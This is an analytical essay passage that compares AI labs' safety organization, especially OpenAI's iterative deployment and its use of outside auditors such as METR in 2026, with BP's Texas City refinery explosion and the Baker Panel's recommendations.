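Robinson's essay in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken," makes the most direct argument that AI developers should learn from industries like BP's. He wrote that AI companies were not being careful enough and needed safeguards closer to those in nuclear power and aviation, according to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). He wanted layers of backup and careful planning so that an ordinary human mistake could not cause a disaster. Robinson had overseen OpenAI's safety reports and knew its practices well, but his authority on how nuclear plants operate is less obvious.

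Robinson was criticizing what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, in which the company releases a system and strengthens its safeguards as problems emerge. There is a serious case for this approach. Refineries had known for decades that a flare was safer than an open vent stack, but AI developers often don't know which failures to expect until people use a model, and planning alone may not reveal the failures that a limited release would. Robinson himself argued that the industry had not even defined alignment, and it is hard to write an engineering standard for something nobody can define.

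But Texas City also shows that people can learn the wrong lesson from trial and error. Crews had overfilled the tower in most startups for years without disaster, so overfilling became normal. An AI lab that releases a dozen models without a catastrophe may have safeguards that work, or may only have been lucky, and it can't tell which from the number of releases. Iterative deployment is safest where failures are small, visible and reversible, and where someone records the near misses.

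Robinson's essay also probably understates the engineering differences between AI and older industries and overstates how much AI developers can gain by imitating them. The practices developers can most easily borrow are organizational, such as clear ownership of each safety task, a rule against starting up with broken instruments, and a way to report problems without fear. The technical safeguards would have to be new. OpenAI replied to the essay that it keeps its models from becoming more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. The attack on Hugging Face is evidence against the first claim, while the shelved Astra launch supports the second.

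Three other differences limit how far the Texas City comparison applies to AI labs. The most obvious is that Texas City's managers were dividing a shrinking budget, while leading AI developers have been growing. A lab that finds a gap in its safety work can therefore usually afford to hire someone to fill it, but growth leaves labs short of experienced people and time.

The two cases also differ in speed. Texas City's equipment deteriorated over more than a decade under two owners, whereas the main events at OpenAI took place between July and early October 2026. The British method for reviewing a reorganization includes a check six months to a year afterward. At the average rate of launches during Robinson's time, OpenAI would release two or three advanced models before that check was due. A lab would need to check much sooner, perhaps before each launch. But it would not have to wait ten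 years to learn that a change had been a mistake.

Finally, investigators could trace the Texas City explosion to a particular tower, stack and group of trailers. Neither AI consolidation has led to a comparable event. The mechanisms at BP stand out partly because we know an explosion followed, and companies that reorganize their safety teams without trouble rarely make the news. A fair test would compare labs that reorganized with labs that did not, using the same record of incidents for both.

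### Outside monitors

Nuclear power also relies on outside oversight, and a company that copied the industry's practices without its resident federal inspectors would leave out much of what keeps nuclear plants safe. The Baker Panel recommended a weaker form of outside oversight for BP, an independent monitor.

METR's work for OpenAI in 2026 was narrower, because OpenAI asked it to audit a single incident. Such an audit can establish in detail what went wrong, but it is not designed to detect that a safety team has lost its experienced people or that overdue work is piling up. The three fired employees urged OpenAI to keep its commitment to embed outside auditors in the company, which would be much closer to the Panel's monitor. They also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end METR's work or restrict its access. OpenAI told Bloomberg that it was working more with outside testers.

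A monitor's access depends on people as well as documents. Losing Korbak could have slowed METR's work even if OpenAI had good reason to fire him, because his replacement would need time to learn the case. The Baker Panel's monitor would report to BP's board, so a manager who obstructed the monitor would have had to explain this to the directors. An auditor whose main contact works on the team being audited has less protection against obstruction.

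AI executives made a broader promise after a White House meeting in late September 2026, when they said they had committed to internal controls and outside analysts as a form of self-regulation, Japan Today reported. The commitment is voluntary, so its value depends on how much the companies let those analysts see.

Outside analysts could produce independent accounts of how AI developers manage safety after a reorganization, if they examine the organization as well as the models and publish what they find. But they may have little to compare a lab with except its own policies, whereas the auditors who examined Texas City after BP's settlement with OSHA could compare each unit with an existing federal standard.

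These analysts' work can still be useful if the companies choose and pay them. BP appointed the Baker Panel, which had no power to compel evidence, but the Panel still published findings that embarrassed the company because BP let it question staff at every refinery. Auditors who see only a lab's models and test results would have no way to learn about the kinds of problems that operators described to Telos and the Baker Panel, including deadlines, neglected work and the risks of speaking up.
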